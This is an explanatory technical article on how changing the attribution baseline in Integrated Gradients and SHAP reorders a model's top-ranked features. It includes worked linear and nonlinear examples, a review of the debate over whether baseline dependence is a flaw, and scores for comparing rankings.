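# How much the top-ranked features change when the attribution baseline changes

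## What a baseline is and how a feature ranking is built on it

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output for one input, such as a loan application or a photograph. They give each feature of the input, such as the applicant's income or a single pixel, a number called its attribution, which represents how much the feature contributed to the output. People usually sort the features by attribution and look only at the top few. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most widely used methods, compute attributions by comparing the input with a reference, so changing the reference can change which features rank at the top.

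In *Do not explain without context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) trained a credit-scoring model on ten variables to predict trouble with a loan. They then used SHAP to explain the same model's prediction for a single applicant against several groups of customers. Monthly income ranked first when the applicant was compared with all applicants. When the comparison group was only customers who had defaulted, income mattered less and ranked below both the number of times the applicant had been 90 days late with a payment and the applicant's use of revolving credit. Credit use also changed direction, pushing the prediction up in the comparison with all applicants and down in the comparison with defaulters.

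The reference input in such a comparison is the *attribution baseline*. It stands for "feature absent", because a model that expects ten numbers cannot run on seven. A *background distribution* is a set or distribution of reference inputs used in the same way, like the group of defaulters above. A *ranking* lists the features in order of attribution, by absolute size unless described as signed.

Researchers often check a ranking with a deletion test, in which they overwrite the top-ranked features and measure how far the model's output or accuracy falls. The value they substitute is the *replacement value*, which is easy to confuse with the baseline but is chosen separately. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared six kinds of attribution baseline on tabular data, but always overwrote the top features with random noise.

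### Integrated Gradients and completeness

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients to fix a weakness of plain gradients. A feature's gradient measures how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. It can be zero even for a very important feature, because the output of many networks levels off once a feature is large enough. The paper's example is a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient gives x no credit, even though raising x from 0 to 2 caused the entire increase in the output.

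Integrated Gradients collects gradients along the entire way from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i\bigl(z(\alpha)\bigr)\,d\alpha, \qquad z(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$$

Here x is the input, x′ the baseline, i the feature, and gᵢ the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ of the model's output f. The factor in front of the integral is the distance between the feature's value and its baseline value. The integral is the average of gᵢ along the straight line from the baseline to the input, which the point z(α) follows as α runs from 0 to 1. An attribution is therefore a distance times an average gradient. In the one-variable example with a baseline of 0, the distance is 2 and the gradient is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the other half, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found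 20 to 300 steps sufficient in most cases.

This formula uses the baseline to compute the distance and to define the line along which the gradients accumulate. Changing the baseline can reorder features by affecting either the distance or the line.

The attributions have a fixed total, a property called *completeness*:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = f(x) - f(x')$$

The proof uses the chain rule. Along the straight line, the output depends only on α, and its rate of change at any point is the sum, over all features, of each feature's distance times its gradient there. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in output, and integrating the sum term by term gives the sum of the attributions, so the two are equal. The proof requires a function that has gradients almost everywhere, as ordinary networks do.

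The attributions therefore divide the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features, and this difference changes with f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues advised developers to pick a baseline with an output near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly f(x) and a reader can mostly ignore the baseline. They also used completeness to check the calculation, which needs more steps if the sum of the attributions is far from the difference.

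Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½, so they tie. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1, because only x₂ had to change, so x₂ ranks first. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, and each is correct for its own baseline.

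### Shapley values and the filling-in of absent features

SHAP takes its numbers from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. Suppose the employees arrive one at a time in random order, and each arrival raises or lowers the profit by some amount. An employee's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. For a model, the features are the employees and the output is the profit:

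$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all d features, S is a group of features that does not include i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The term in brackets is how much the output changes when feature i joins S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

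No baseline appears in this formula. It comes in through v, because someone has to decide what the model receives in place of the features outside S. With a single baseline, the absent features take their values from x′:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})$$

With a background distribution D, v(S) is the average of the same expression over reference inputs from D. For example, the loan applicant in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) has a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. To find the value of payment history on its own, the software keeps the good history, takes savings and loan size from another person in the background data, and runs the model on this hybrid. It repeats this with more people and averages the outputs. Some hybrids will describe applicants who could hardly exist. These are *out-of-distribution inputs*, meaning inputs unlike the model's training data,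 and training does not constrain the model's output for them.

A background distribution does not remove the choice of baseline. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) contains a proof that the Shapley value against a background set is exactly the average of the Shapley values against each member taken as a single baseline:

$$\phi_i(f, x, D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x' \in D} \phi_i(f, x, x')$$

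Choosing the members of D means choosing the baselines. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (October 2026) makes this choice explicit. It compares each declined applicant with 50 applicants from a band just above the pass mark (30 in one dataset). The characteristics are grouped into six blocks, so each reference takes 2⁶ = 64 runs of the model, and 50 references take 3,200 runs per applicant. The study has two policies for choosing the references. One draws broadly on the near-passing group, to show how the applicant differs from successful applicants in general. The other prefers people whom the model's decision trees treat much like the applicant, to provide a comparison with their nearest successful neighbours.

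Another version fills in absent features *conditionally*, from cases that match the input on the features still present. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) treats it as a separate extension of the Shapley value with its own definition of v. The combinations stay realistic, but features that the model never uses receive credit if they correlate with features it does use. Chen and colleagues report a mortality model without body mass index among its inputs, for which conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index high importance because it correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. The term "interventional" usually means filling in from the background data without regard to the features present, and Sarpong and Commey use it this way, but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it only for values that follow a causal model of the data.

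Even with the same baseline, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can give different attributions. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, whose smaller value determines the output, while the Shapley value assigns half to each feature. Measuring the effect of the baseline therefore requires holding the method fixed.

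*Expected gradients* carries the averaging over a background distribution back to Integrated Gradients:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x; D) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Whether the averaging also steadies the top of the ranking is an empirical matter.

### Common baselines and the meaning of "absent"

A player can be left out of a game, but the absence of a model input has to be represented by a chosen value. Setting every input to zero, the obvious choice, can result in no importance being assigned to features that matter. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Distill, 2020) gives the example of a model that has correctly learned from health records that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0, it doesn't differ from the all-zeros baseline, so Integrated Gradients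 gives it no importance, even though a reading of 0 would be fatal. Black pixels likewise get no importance against a black baseline image, which is why the black parts of a killer whale stay dark in an attribution map for "killer whale".

The usual alternatives each come with an idea of absence of their own.

| Baseline | What "absent" means | Known trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector or black image | The value 0 | Zero may carry meaning; features at 0 get no credit |
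| Mean or median of the data | The typical value | The mean of a coded category may describe nobody |
| Blurred input | The input without its fine detail | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Uniform noise | Any valid value, all equally likely | Some values match the input by chance |
| Gaussian noise | The input's own value plus a random error | Depends on the chosen width of the noise |
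| Maximum distance | The valid value farthest from the input's | Retains information about the input |
| Training data | A value from some real case | Depends on which cases go in |
| Neutral or maximum-entropy | A state in which the model favours no class | Differs from model to model |
| Mask token | A placeholder where a word stood | Suits only models that met the placeholder in training |

Zero is the most common baseline and the one whose meaning varies most. Chen and colleagues compare two versions of one linear model that differ only in how they code gender. For the same male input and the same prediction, the attribution for gender is 0 when male is coded as 0 and −10 when male is coded as 1. A mean baseline gives the same attribution under both codings, but its reference person is half male and half female. Haug and colleagues raise a related objection about features whose numbers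 are only labels. If 0, 1, 2 and 3 stand for four categories, 0 is one of those categories and does not represent a missing value. Many analysts also rescale each continuous feature to have a mean of zero before training, which makes the zero baseline and the mean baseline identical for those features.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-zeros embedding as the baseline. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model, and no word corresponds to the all-zeros one. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents the limiting case of an unimportant word.

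The maximum-distance baseline sets every pixel far from its original value, and was meant to stop attributions from missing pixels that match the baseline's colour. However, *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) notes that object outlines remain visible in it, so it does not represent a lack of information. That paper also distinguishes baselines that are uninformative for people, for the data and for the model. It proposes one of the last kind, using the entropy of the model's output (its spread over the possible classes) to measure how much information is left. The neutral baseline that Haug and colleagues describe, an input on the model's decision boundary, is also defined by the model's output. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, specify the reference itself as an output, with the same probability for every class. Their algorithm then moves the input step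 by step towards a point where the model's prediction is close to that output. The path still ends at a particular input, and completeness holds relative to the endpoint that the algorithm actually reaches.

Haug and colleagues classify baselines by whether they are the same for every input (static) or can vary with it (dynamic), and by whether recomputing them always gives the same result (deterministic) or can give a different one (stochastic).

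There is still no standard baseline. *Best of both worlds* (2021) lists six "uninformative" baselines for images, including a zero image, noise, a pixel-wise median and an entropy-maximising input, and reports most of its main results with an all-ones image. In other fields, it is hard even to identify a candidate. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that for a system like the atmosphere, the "null" state could be the climatological average for the day, a reference forecast, or another run from the same set of forecasts, depending on what the explanation is for.

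### From attributions to a ranking

Sorting the attributions looks like the trivial part, but it involves two more decisions.

One concerns the sign. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* describes the magnitude of a Shapley value as how much a feature influences the prediction, and the sign as the direction of that influence. If three features have attributions of +0.3, −0.5 and +0.1, an absolute ranking puts the −0.5 first and a signed ranking puts it last. Absolute rankings are common in benchmarks. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which compares attribution methods on tabular data, divides each absolute attribution by the sum of them all, so that every input's scores are positive and add up to 1. This keeps the order by size but loses the direction. Woźnica and colleagues explain a model's valuation of a football goalkeeper whose reflexes score 82. Compared with all players, his reflexes add to his value.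 They add less when he is compared with other goalkeepers, and they subtract from his value when he is compared with the most highly valued goalkeepers. A feature can keep the same place in an absolute ranking even when its sign reverses in this way.

In an image, each pixel has three colour channels, and each channel gets its own attribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adds the three attributions and then takes the absolute value, so a positive attribution for red and a negative one for blue can cancel and lower the pixel's rank. Taking absolute values before adding would prevent this cancellation.

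The other decision is whether to rank features for one input or across many. A *local* ranking orders the features for a single prediction, which is what a declined applicant would want. A *global* ranking combines attributions over many inputs, often as the mean of their absolute values, and describes the model's behaviour over a dataset. The two can differ considerably. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* applies Integrated Gradients to the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection that traces a butterfly-shaped pattern, with the system's mean state as the baseline. Globally, y is the most important variable, but all three variables have little importance near the centre of the pattern, and x and z have moderate importance on the wings. A state near the centre still has a top-ranked variable, but when all three scores are close to zero, a small shift in the baseline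 can change which variable ranks first.

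## Theory: why a change of baseline reorders features

A linear model is the easiest place to see the effect, because a reader can check every number by hand. Let the output be f(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ. The gradient for feature i is wᵢ everywhere, so its average along any line is also wᵢ, and Integrated Gradients gives

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

For a linear model, the Shapley value of feature i with a single baseline is also wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Adding feature i to a group of present features switches its value from x′ᵢ to xᵢ, which changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) regardless of which other features are present. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all the orders in which features can be added, so it equals the same amount. With a background distribution, the feature's mean over the background replaces x′ᵢ.

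The table applies this formula to one input of a model with six features and no constant term, first with a baseline of zeros and then with another baseline, B, which could be the average of some dataset. It ranks features by the absolute size of their attributions.

| Feature | Weight | Input | Attribution from zeros | Rank from zeros | Value in B | Attribution from B | Rank from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
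| 1 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4 | 2.0 | −5.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 5 | −2 | 1.5 | −3 | 3 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Sum | | | 13.4 | | | −4.6 | |

Feature 2 falls from first to last because the input's value of 2 is far from 0 but almost equal to B's 1.9. Feature 1 rises from fourth to first and changes sign because 0.6 is above 0 but well below 2.0. Only feature 5 is in the top three under both baselines. The next section gives scores for this level of agreement.

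Both columns satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. The output is 13.4 for the input, 0 for the zero baseline and 18.0 for B, so the sums are 13.4 and 13.4 − 18.0 = −4.6. The calculation is exact, without sampling, so the baseline alone accounts for the reordering.

### When two features can swap

Feature i outranks feature j by absolute size when |wᵢ||xᵢ − x′ᵢ| is larger than |wⱼ||xⱼ − x′ⱼ|. As long as wᵢ and xⱼ − x′ⱼ are not zero, this is the same as

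$$\frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{|x_j - x'_j|} > \frac{|w_j|}{|w_i|}$$

The right-hand side is a threshold that depends only on the model. The left-hand side is the ratio of the two features' distances from the baseline, so the features swap order when a new baseline moves that ratio across the threshold. For features 1 and 2, the threshold is 3/4. The ratio is 0.6/2 = 0.3 from the zero baseline, which ranks feature 2 higher, and 1.4/0.1 = 14 from B, which ranks feature 1 higher.

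In a linear model with no zero weights, an analyst who is free to choose any baseline can produce any ranking of an input's features. Setting x′ᵢ = xᵢ − rᵢ/wᵢ gives each feature an attribution of rᵢ, although many of the resulting baselines would be absurd as inputs.

Some changes of baseline cannot swap the ranks of a given pair of features. If the baseline values of both features stay the same, so do their attributions. If the change multiplies both features' distances from the input by the same factor, as happens when the baseline moves straight towards the input, the ratio of their attributions stays the same. A feature with a weight of zero has an attribution of zero under every baseline, so it can tie with another feature but never overtake it.

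Restricting the baselines to a plausible range gives a more useful guarantee. If feature i is always at least a distance l from its baseline value, and feature j is never more than u from its own, then feature i ranks above feature j whenever |wᵢ|l > |wⱼ|u. If every baseline value in the example lies between 0 and 3, feature 4, with a value of 5, is at least 2 away and has an attribution of at least 2. Feature 6, with a value of 2, is at most 2 away and has an attribution of at most 1, so no baseline in that range can rank it above feature 4.

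Changing the baseline can reverse a ranking by absolute attribution while leaving the signed ranking unchanged. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) reports SHAP values for a model that adds its four inputs with equal weight, at x = (1, 2, 3, 4). A background of zeros gave 1, 2, 3 and 4. A background of 100 points drawn uniformly between 0 and 10 gave −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. The second background lowers every attribution by roughly 5, which preserves the signed order but makes the smallest attribution the largest in absolute size and reverses the rest of the absolute ranking accordingly.

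### What nonlinearity adds

In a linear model, the baseline affects only each feature's distance from its baseline value, since the gradient is the same everywhere. In a nonlinear model, it also affects the average gradient, so features can swap ranks in ways that the linear condition rules out.

*Saturation* is one reason. Sarpong and Commey use the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from zero and then levels off. Suppose that a model adds half of another feature to it:

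$$f(x_1, x_2) = (1 - e^{-5x_1}) + 0.5\,x_2$$

At the input (1, 1), a zero baseline gives x₁ an attribution of 0.993 and x₂ an attribution of 0.5. Moving the baseline to (0.5, 0.5) halves the distance from baseline to input for both features. In a linear model, this would halve both attributions and preserve their order. Here the attributions become 0.075 and 0.25, so x₂ ranks first. The order changes because most of the increase in the curve for x₁ occurs before x₁ reaches 0.5, and an attribution measured from that point leaves out most of the increase.

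Large networks show the same pattern. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, along the line from the baseline to the image. The output climbs early and then flattens, so the large gradients are close to the baseline. This part of the line contributes most to the attributions, and it also moves most when the baseline changes.

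*Interactions* let the baseline value of one feature alter the attribution of another. For the product x₁x₂, Integrated Gradients and the baseline Shapley value both give

$$\phi_1 = (x_1 - x'_1)\,\frac{x_2 + x'_2}{2}$$

Suppose f = x₁x₂ + 0.8x₃ and the input is (1, 1, 1). In the attribution to x₁, the average of x₂ and its baseline value replaces the weight from the linear model. With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the attributions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so x₃ ranks first. With a baseline of (0, 1, 0), they are 1, 0 and 0.8, so x₁ ranks first. The order of x₁ and x₃ reverses even though only the baseline value of x₂ changed.

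Third, the comparison can involve *out-of-distribution inputs*. In Sarpong and Commey, the straight line from a zero baseline starts well outside the region covered by the data. A baseline inside that region can avoid this. Two baselines may therefore rank features differently because of how the model behaves on inputs it will never receive in use. The problem also varies with the method. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* notes that, with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients evaluates the model on dimmer versions of a photograph, while the baseline Shapley value uses mixtures of black and original pixels, which are less realistic.

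Conditional filling-in avoids such mixtures but is sensitive to whether feature values match exactly. Suppose that the input shares no exact value with any training example. Every non-empty group of features then matches only the input itself, so the first feature added is credited with the whole difference in output and the others get nothing. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same attribution, so the features can't be ranked. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* reports that adding a tiny amount of noise has this effect on a ten-feature diabetes dataset. Counting near-matches as matches prevents this, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be.

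### Features that match the baseline

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients assigned zero attribution to the black parts of the killer whale, and a baseline of any other constant colour does the same to pixels of that colour. Shapley values have the same problem. Replacing a feature's value with an identical baseline value leaves the model's input unchanged, so every term in the average is zero, however strongly the model responds to the feature. Features whose values are close to the baseline also lose most of their attribution. In the six-feature example, feature 2 has the second-largest weight but ranks last with baseline B.

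The maximum-distance baseline is constructed so that no feature value matches it. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), which covers multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, objects that this baseline is correlated with the data and doesn't let the analyst set the model's output at the baseline. Averaging over random baselines deals with chance matches, but in a linear model a feature still gets zero attribution when its value equals the baseline mean. For example, if a feature has weight w and its value is 0 in half the baselines and 10 in the other half, an input value of 5 gets +5w from the first half and −5w from the second. These cancel to zero, even though no baseline has a value of 5.

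This isn't obviously a defect. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss a model that adds two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each either 1 or 2. The probability of a 2 is p for x₁ and q for x₂. At the input (2, 2), measured against the average output, the attributions are 1 − p and 1 − q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, x₁ gets 0.1 and x₂ gets 0.9, although the model treats them identically and their values are equal. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* had presented this example as a violation of symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable features with equal values receive equal credit. Janzing and colleagues consider the result sensible. A 2 is common for x₁ but rare for x₂, so x₂ contributes more to making the output unusual, and a value exactly at its mean would contribute nothing.

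That seems right for explaining why an output is unusual, but it doesn't help determine whether a classifier uses the black parts of a whale.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) argued in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that an attribution should not change when a transformation of the data makes no difference to the model. They trained a network on MNIST, handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, then subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network for the shifted images. If the shift is m and the first layer computes wᵀx + b, replacing b with b − wᵀm cancels the shift. The two networks differ only in that bias, so they have the same gradients and outputs for corresponding images. Plain gradients gave identical maps for both networks, but Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave different ones.

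This happens because zero represents a different image in each encoding. It is black when pixels run from 0 to 1, and white when they run from −1 to 0. In general, explaining the shifted network from a baseline of zero is equivalent to explaining the original network from a baseline of −m. Shifting the input therefore changes the baseline, even if nobody intends it to. In the six-feature example, an engineer who subtracts B from the data, adjusts the model's constant term to compensate and keeps the default baseline of zero will get the ranking from B.

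*The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes a property called *affine scale invariance*, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change, provided that the baseline value is converted in the same way. Integrated Gradients and the baseline Shapley value both have this property. Suppose a linear model has a weight of w per degree Celsius, the input is 20°C and the baseline is 0°C. The attribution is 20w. In Fahrenheit, the input is 68, the baseline is 32 and the weight is 5w/9 per degree, so the attribution is still 20w. If the analyst converts the input but leaves the baseline at 0, the attribution becomes 37.8w, because 0°F is much colder than 0°C.

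The methods are therefore consistent when the baseline shifts with the data. The inconsistency comes from using zero as the baseline in both encodings, although zero means something different in each. When Kindermans and colleagues instead used the smallest pixel value in the data, which is black in both encodings, the two maps agreed. That baseline failed when they added a checkerboard pattern to every image, because a single value for all pixels cannot follow a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. A baseline computed separately for each feature, such as the training mean, would follow it. Among the attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from the covariance of the data, was unaffected.

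In one test, Kindermans and colleagues designed a shift from a hand-drawn cat, and the attribution map for a digit then showed a cat. Anyone looking at the map would notice, but they point out that the same manipulation, or an honest mistake, would be much harder to catch in audio or text. The same is true of a ranked list of credit variables, because a reader can't tell from the list alone that the order is wrong.

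### Different baseline, different question

Many researchers regard dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour. Janzing and colleagues hold that asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes no sense without specifying what the input should have been instead. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* argues from completeness that a new baseline "changes the question being answered". Sarpong and Commey conclude that baseline dependence is a failure only when the researcher does not disclose the baseline or presents a baseline-dependent result as canonical.

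On this view, it can even be useful that a method ignores features that match the baseline. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* suggests explaining a refused loan with a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age. Those features then get zero by design, and all the credit goes to features the applicant can change. The paper acknowledges that choosing a baseline and interpreting the result takes extra mental effort, and that sometimes no choice is compelling.

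The six-feature example supports the defence. With the zero baseline, the attributions explain why the output is 13.4 rather than 0, and with B, why it is 13.4 rather than 18.0. An increase and a shortfall can have different main causes, and feature 1 is the main reason for the shortfall. Geada and colleagues found a practical example in a model of Californian house prices. Random, clustered and complete samples of the training data gave similar SHAP values, but a background chosen to match the lowest price in the dataset gave almost entirely positive ones. Those values explain what makes a block of houses more expensive than the cheapest blocks, a comparison lay readers can easily follow.

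However, this defence is weaker when the model is nonlinear. Asking "why this output rather than that one?" doesn't determine the ranking, because two baselines can have the same output but produce different orders, as (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) did for x₁x₂ + 0.8x₃. Even specifying the complete baseline doesn't determine the attributions, since Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value divided the credit for min(x₁, x₂) differently when both used a baseline of zeros. And when the comparison passes through inputs that could not occur, it is hard to see why anyone would ask the question.

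The critics are concerned with how people use the list. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* introduces Integrated Gradients as a way to learn which features a network relies on, without mentioning there that the method makes a comparison with a baseline. Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers have gone further and read attributions as showing which feature matters more for the underlying phenomenon. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues that the field has long overlooked the baseline, and tries to identify the implicit baseline in each of several gradient-based methods. If specialists have to work out which comparison a method makes, a lay reader has little chance of knowing which comparison the list is based on.

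Geada and colleagues make the complaint in its simplest setting, a model that adds four numbers. They accept that the negative attributions from their uniform background are "correct", but think they poorly reflect how the model works. That intuition depends on how the formula is written. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ is the same function as 20 + Σ(xᵢ − 5), and anyone who first saw the model in that form would take 5 as the natural reference and expect negative attributions.

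Dropping the baseline does not produce a ranking that depends only on the model. In the linear case, ranking by weight depends on units, since recording income in thousands multiplies its weight by a thousand. Ranking by weight times value depends on where each feature's scale has its zero. It takes a comparison with a reference to make features on different scales comparable.

The critics have a stronger case about what a reader can infer from attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour, provided the class of possible models is moderately rich. (Linear means that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions.) The result covers tasks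 such as describing how the model behaves near the input and identifying spurious features. In a model with one feature, for example, completeness forces the attribution to equal f(x) − f(x′), so every function with the same outputs at x and x′ gets the same attribution, whether it is flat or steep near x. The saturating curve has an attribution of 0.993 at x = 1, where its gradient is only 0.034.

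Disclosing the baseline does not solve this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which can work better than many complex attribution methods. For example, someone who wants to know whether a higher income would change a decision can raise the income and run the model again.

If a model ignores a feature, Integrated Gradients and the baseline Shapley value give that feature zero attribution with every baseline. A non-zero attribution, correctly computed, therefore proves that the model uses the feature, whichever baseline was chosen. A zero attribution does not prove that the model ignores the feature, because the feature's input value may equal its baseline value. A feature's rank depends on the model, the input and the baseline together, and it holds more generally only if no plausible baseline would change it.

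## How the change in a ranking is measured

The features of the six-feature linear model rank 2, 4, 5, 1, 3, 6 by absolute attribution from the zero baseline and 1, 5, 3, 4, 6, 2 from baseline B. Several standard measures quantify the difference between two such lists. Some cover the whole list and others only the top, so the choice of measure should depend on how people read the list.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. The study was about disagreement between methods, but the answers apply equally to baselines. Twenty-one of the data scientists called the set of top features the most critical information, and they typically looked at the first five to ten. Nineteen said the signs of the top features mattered, and 18 said their order did.

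### Scores for the whole list

*Spearman's rank correlation* uses the distance each feature moves. If Δᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks and there are d features without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \Delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

Feature 1 moves three places, feature 2 five, features 3 and 4 two each, and features 5 and 6 one each. The squares of these moves add up to 44, so ρ = 1 − 264/210 = −0.26. Feature 2 accounts for 25 of the 44 because the moves are squared.

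*Kendall's rank correlation* is the number of feature pairs in the same order in both lists, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here 6 of the 15 pairs keep their order and 9 reverse it, which gives (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

### Scores for the top of the list

*Top-k overlap* is the number of features that appear in both top-k sets, divided by k. The top three features are {2, 4, 5} with the zero baseline and {1, 3, 5} with baseline B, so the overlap is 1/3. *Jaccard similarity* divides the same count by the number of distinct features across the two sets, which gives 1/5. For a fixed k, an overlap of o always corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of o/(2 − o), but the mean overlap over several inputs does not determine their mean Jaccard similarity. For example, two inputs with top-3 overlaps of 2/3 each have the same mean overlap as two inputs with overlaps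 of 1 and 1/3, but the mean Jaccard similarity is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second.

Neither score depends on the order within the top k. *Rank-biased overlap*, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, takes the overlap at every depth and gives more weight to shallow depths:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{\infty} p^{\ell-1} A_\ell$$

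A_ℓ is the top-ℓ overlap, which stays at 1 once both lists are complete. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall with depth. The first three depths carry 87.5% of the weight with p = 1/2 and 42% with p = 5/6. The overlaps in the example are 0, 0, 1/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 1, so rank-biased overlap is 0.14 with p = 1/2 and 0.58 with p = 5/6. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* sets p = 1 − 1/d, which is 5/6 for six features, to spread the comparison over the whole list.

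Krishna and colleagues define *sign agreement* as the number of features that appear in both top-k sets with the same sign, divided by k. Feature 5 is negative with both baselines, so top-3 sign agreement is 1/3. Feature 1 changes sign, but this doesn't affect the score because it is outside the top three with the zeros baseline. One interviewee described a case in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and called this a clear disagreement. But when only the baseline differs, both signs can be correct, as they are for feature 1.

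### The level expected by chance

A score of 1/3 is hard to interpret unless we know how much unrelated rankings would overlap. If two sets of k features are drawn at random from d, each feature in one set has a probability of k/d of being in the other, so the expected overlap, as a fraction of k, is also k/d. For three features out of six, that is 1/2. An overlap of 1/3 is therefore below the average for chance, but not unusually low, because two random rankings of six features share at most one of their top three half the time.

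The same overlap means something quite different for an image. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and the top 1% is about 502 of them. Two random selections of that size would share about 5 pixels, whereas an overlap of 1/3 means about 167. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, corrects for this by subtracting the expected number of shared features from the observed number r and rescaling:

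$$I = \frac{r - k^2/d}{k - k^2/d}$$

The index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. It is −0.33 for the six features and about 0.33 for the photograph.

The table compares each score for the example with its lowest possible value and its average over random pairs of rankings.

| Measure | Zeros against B | Lowest possible | Average for random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | −0.26 | −1 | 0 |
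| Kendall | −0.20 | −1 | 0 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Top-3 Jaccard | 0.20 | 0 | 0.365 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 1/2 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 5/6 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

A rank-biased overlap of 0.58 looks like moderate agreement, but a complete reversal of the list would score 0.51.

Two rankings made with different baselines can easily agree more than they would by chance, because they come from the same model and features with large weights tend to rank high in both. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* uses a stricter reference, which compares scrambled copies of one shared order.

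### When the whole list and the top disagree

Suppose a model has 20 features, and a new baseline moves the top three to ranks 4 to 6 and the next three to ranks 1 to 3, keeping the order within each group. Six features have each moved three places, so the squared rank differences add up to 54 and Spearman's correlation is 0.96, but the top-3 overlap is 0. Someone who read only the correlation would conclude that the baseline hardly matters, yet an applicant given the top three features as the reasons for a decision would get a completely different list.

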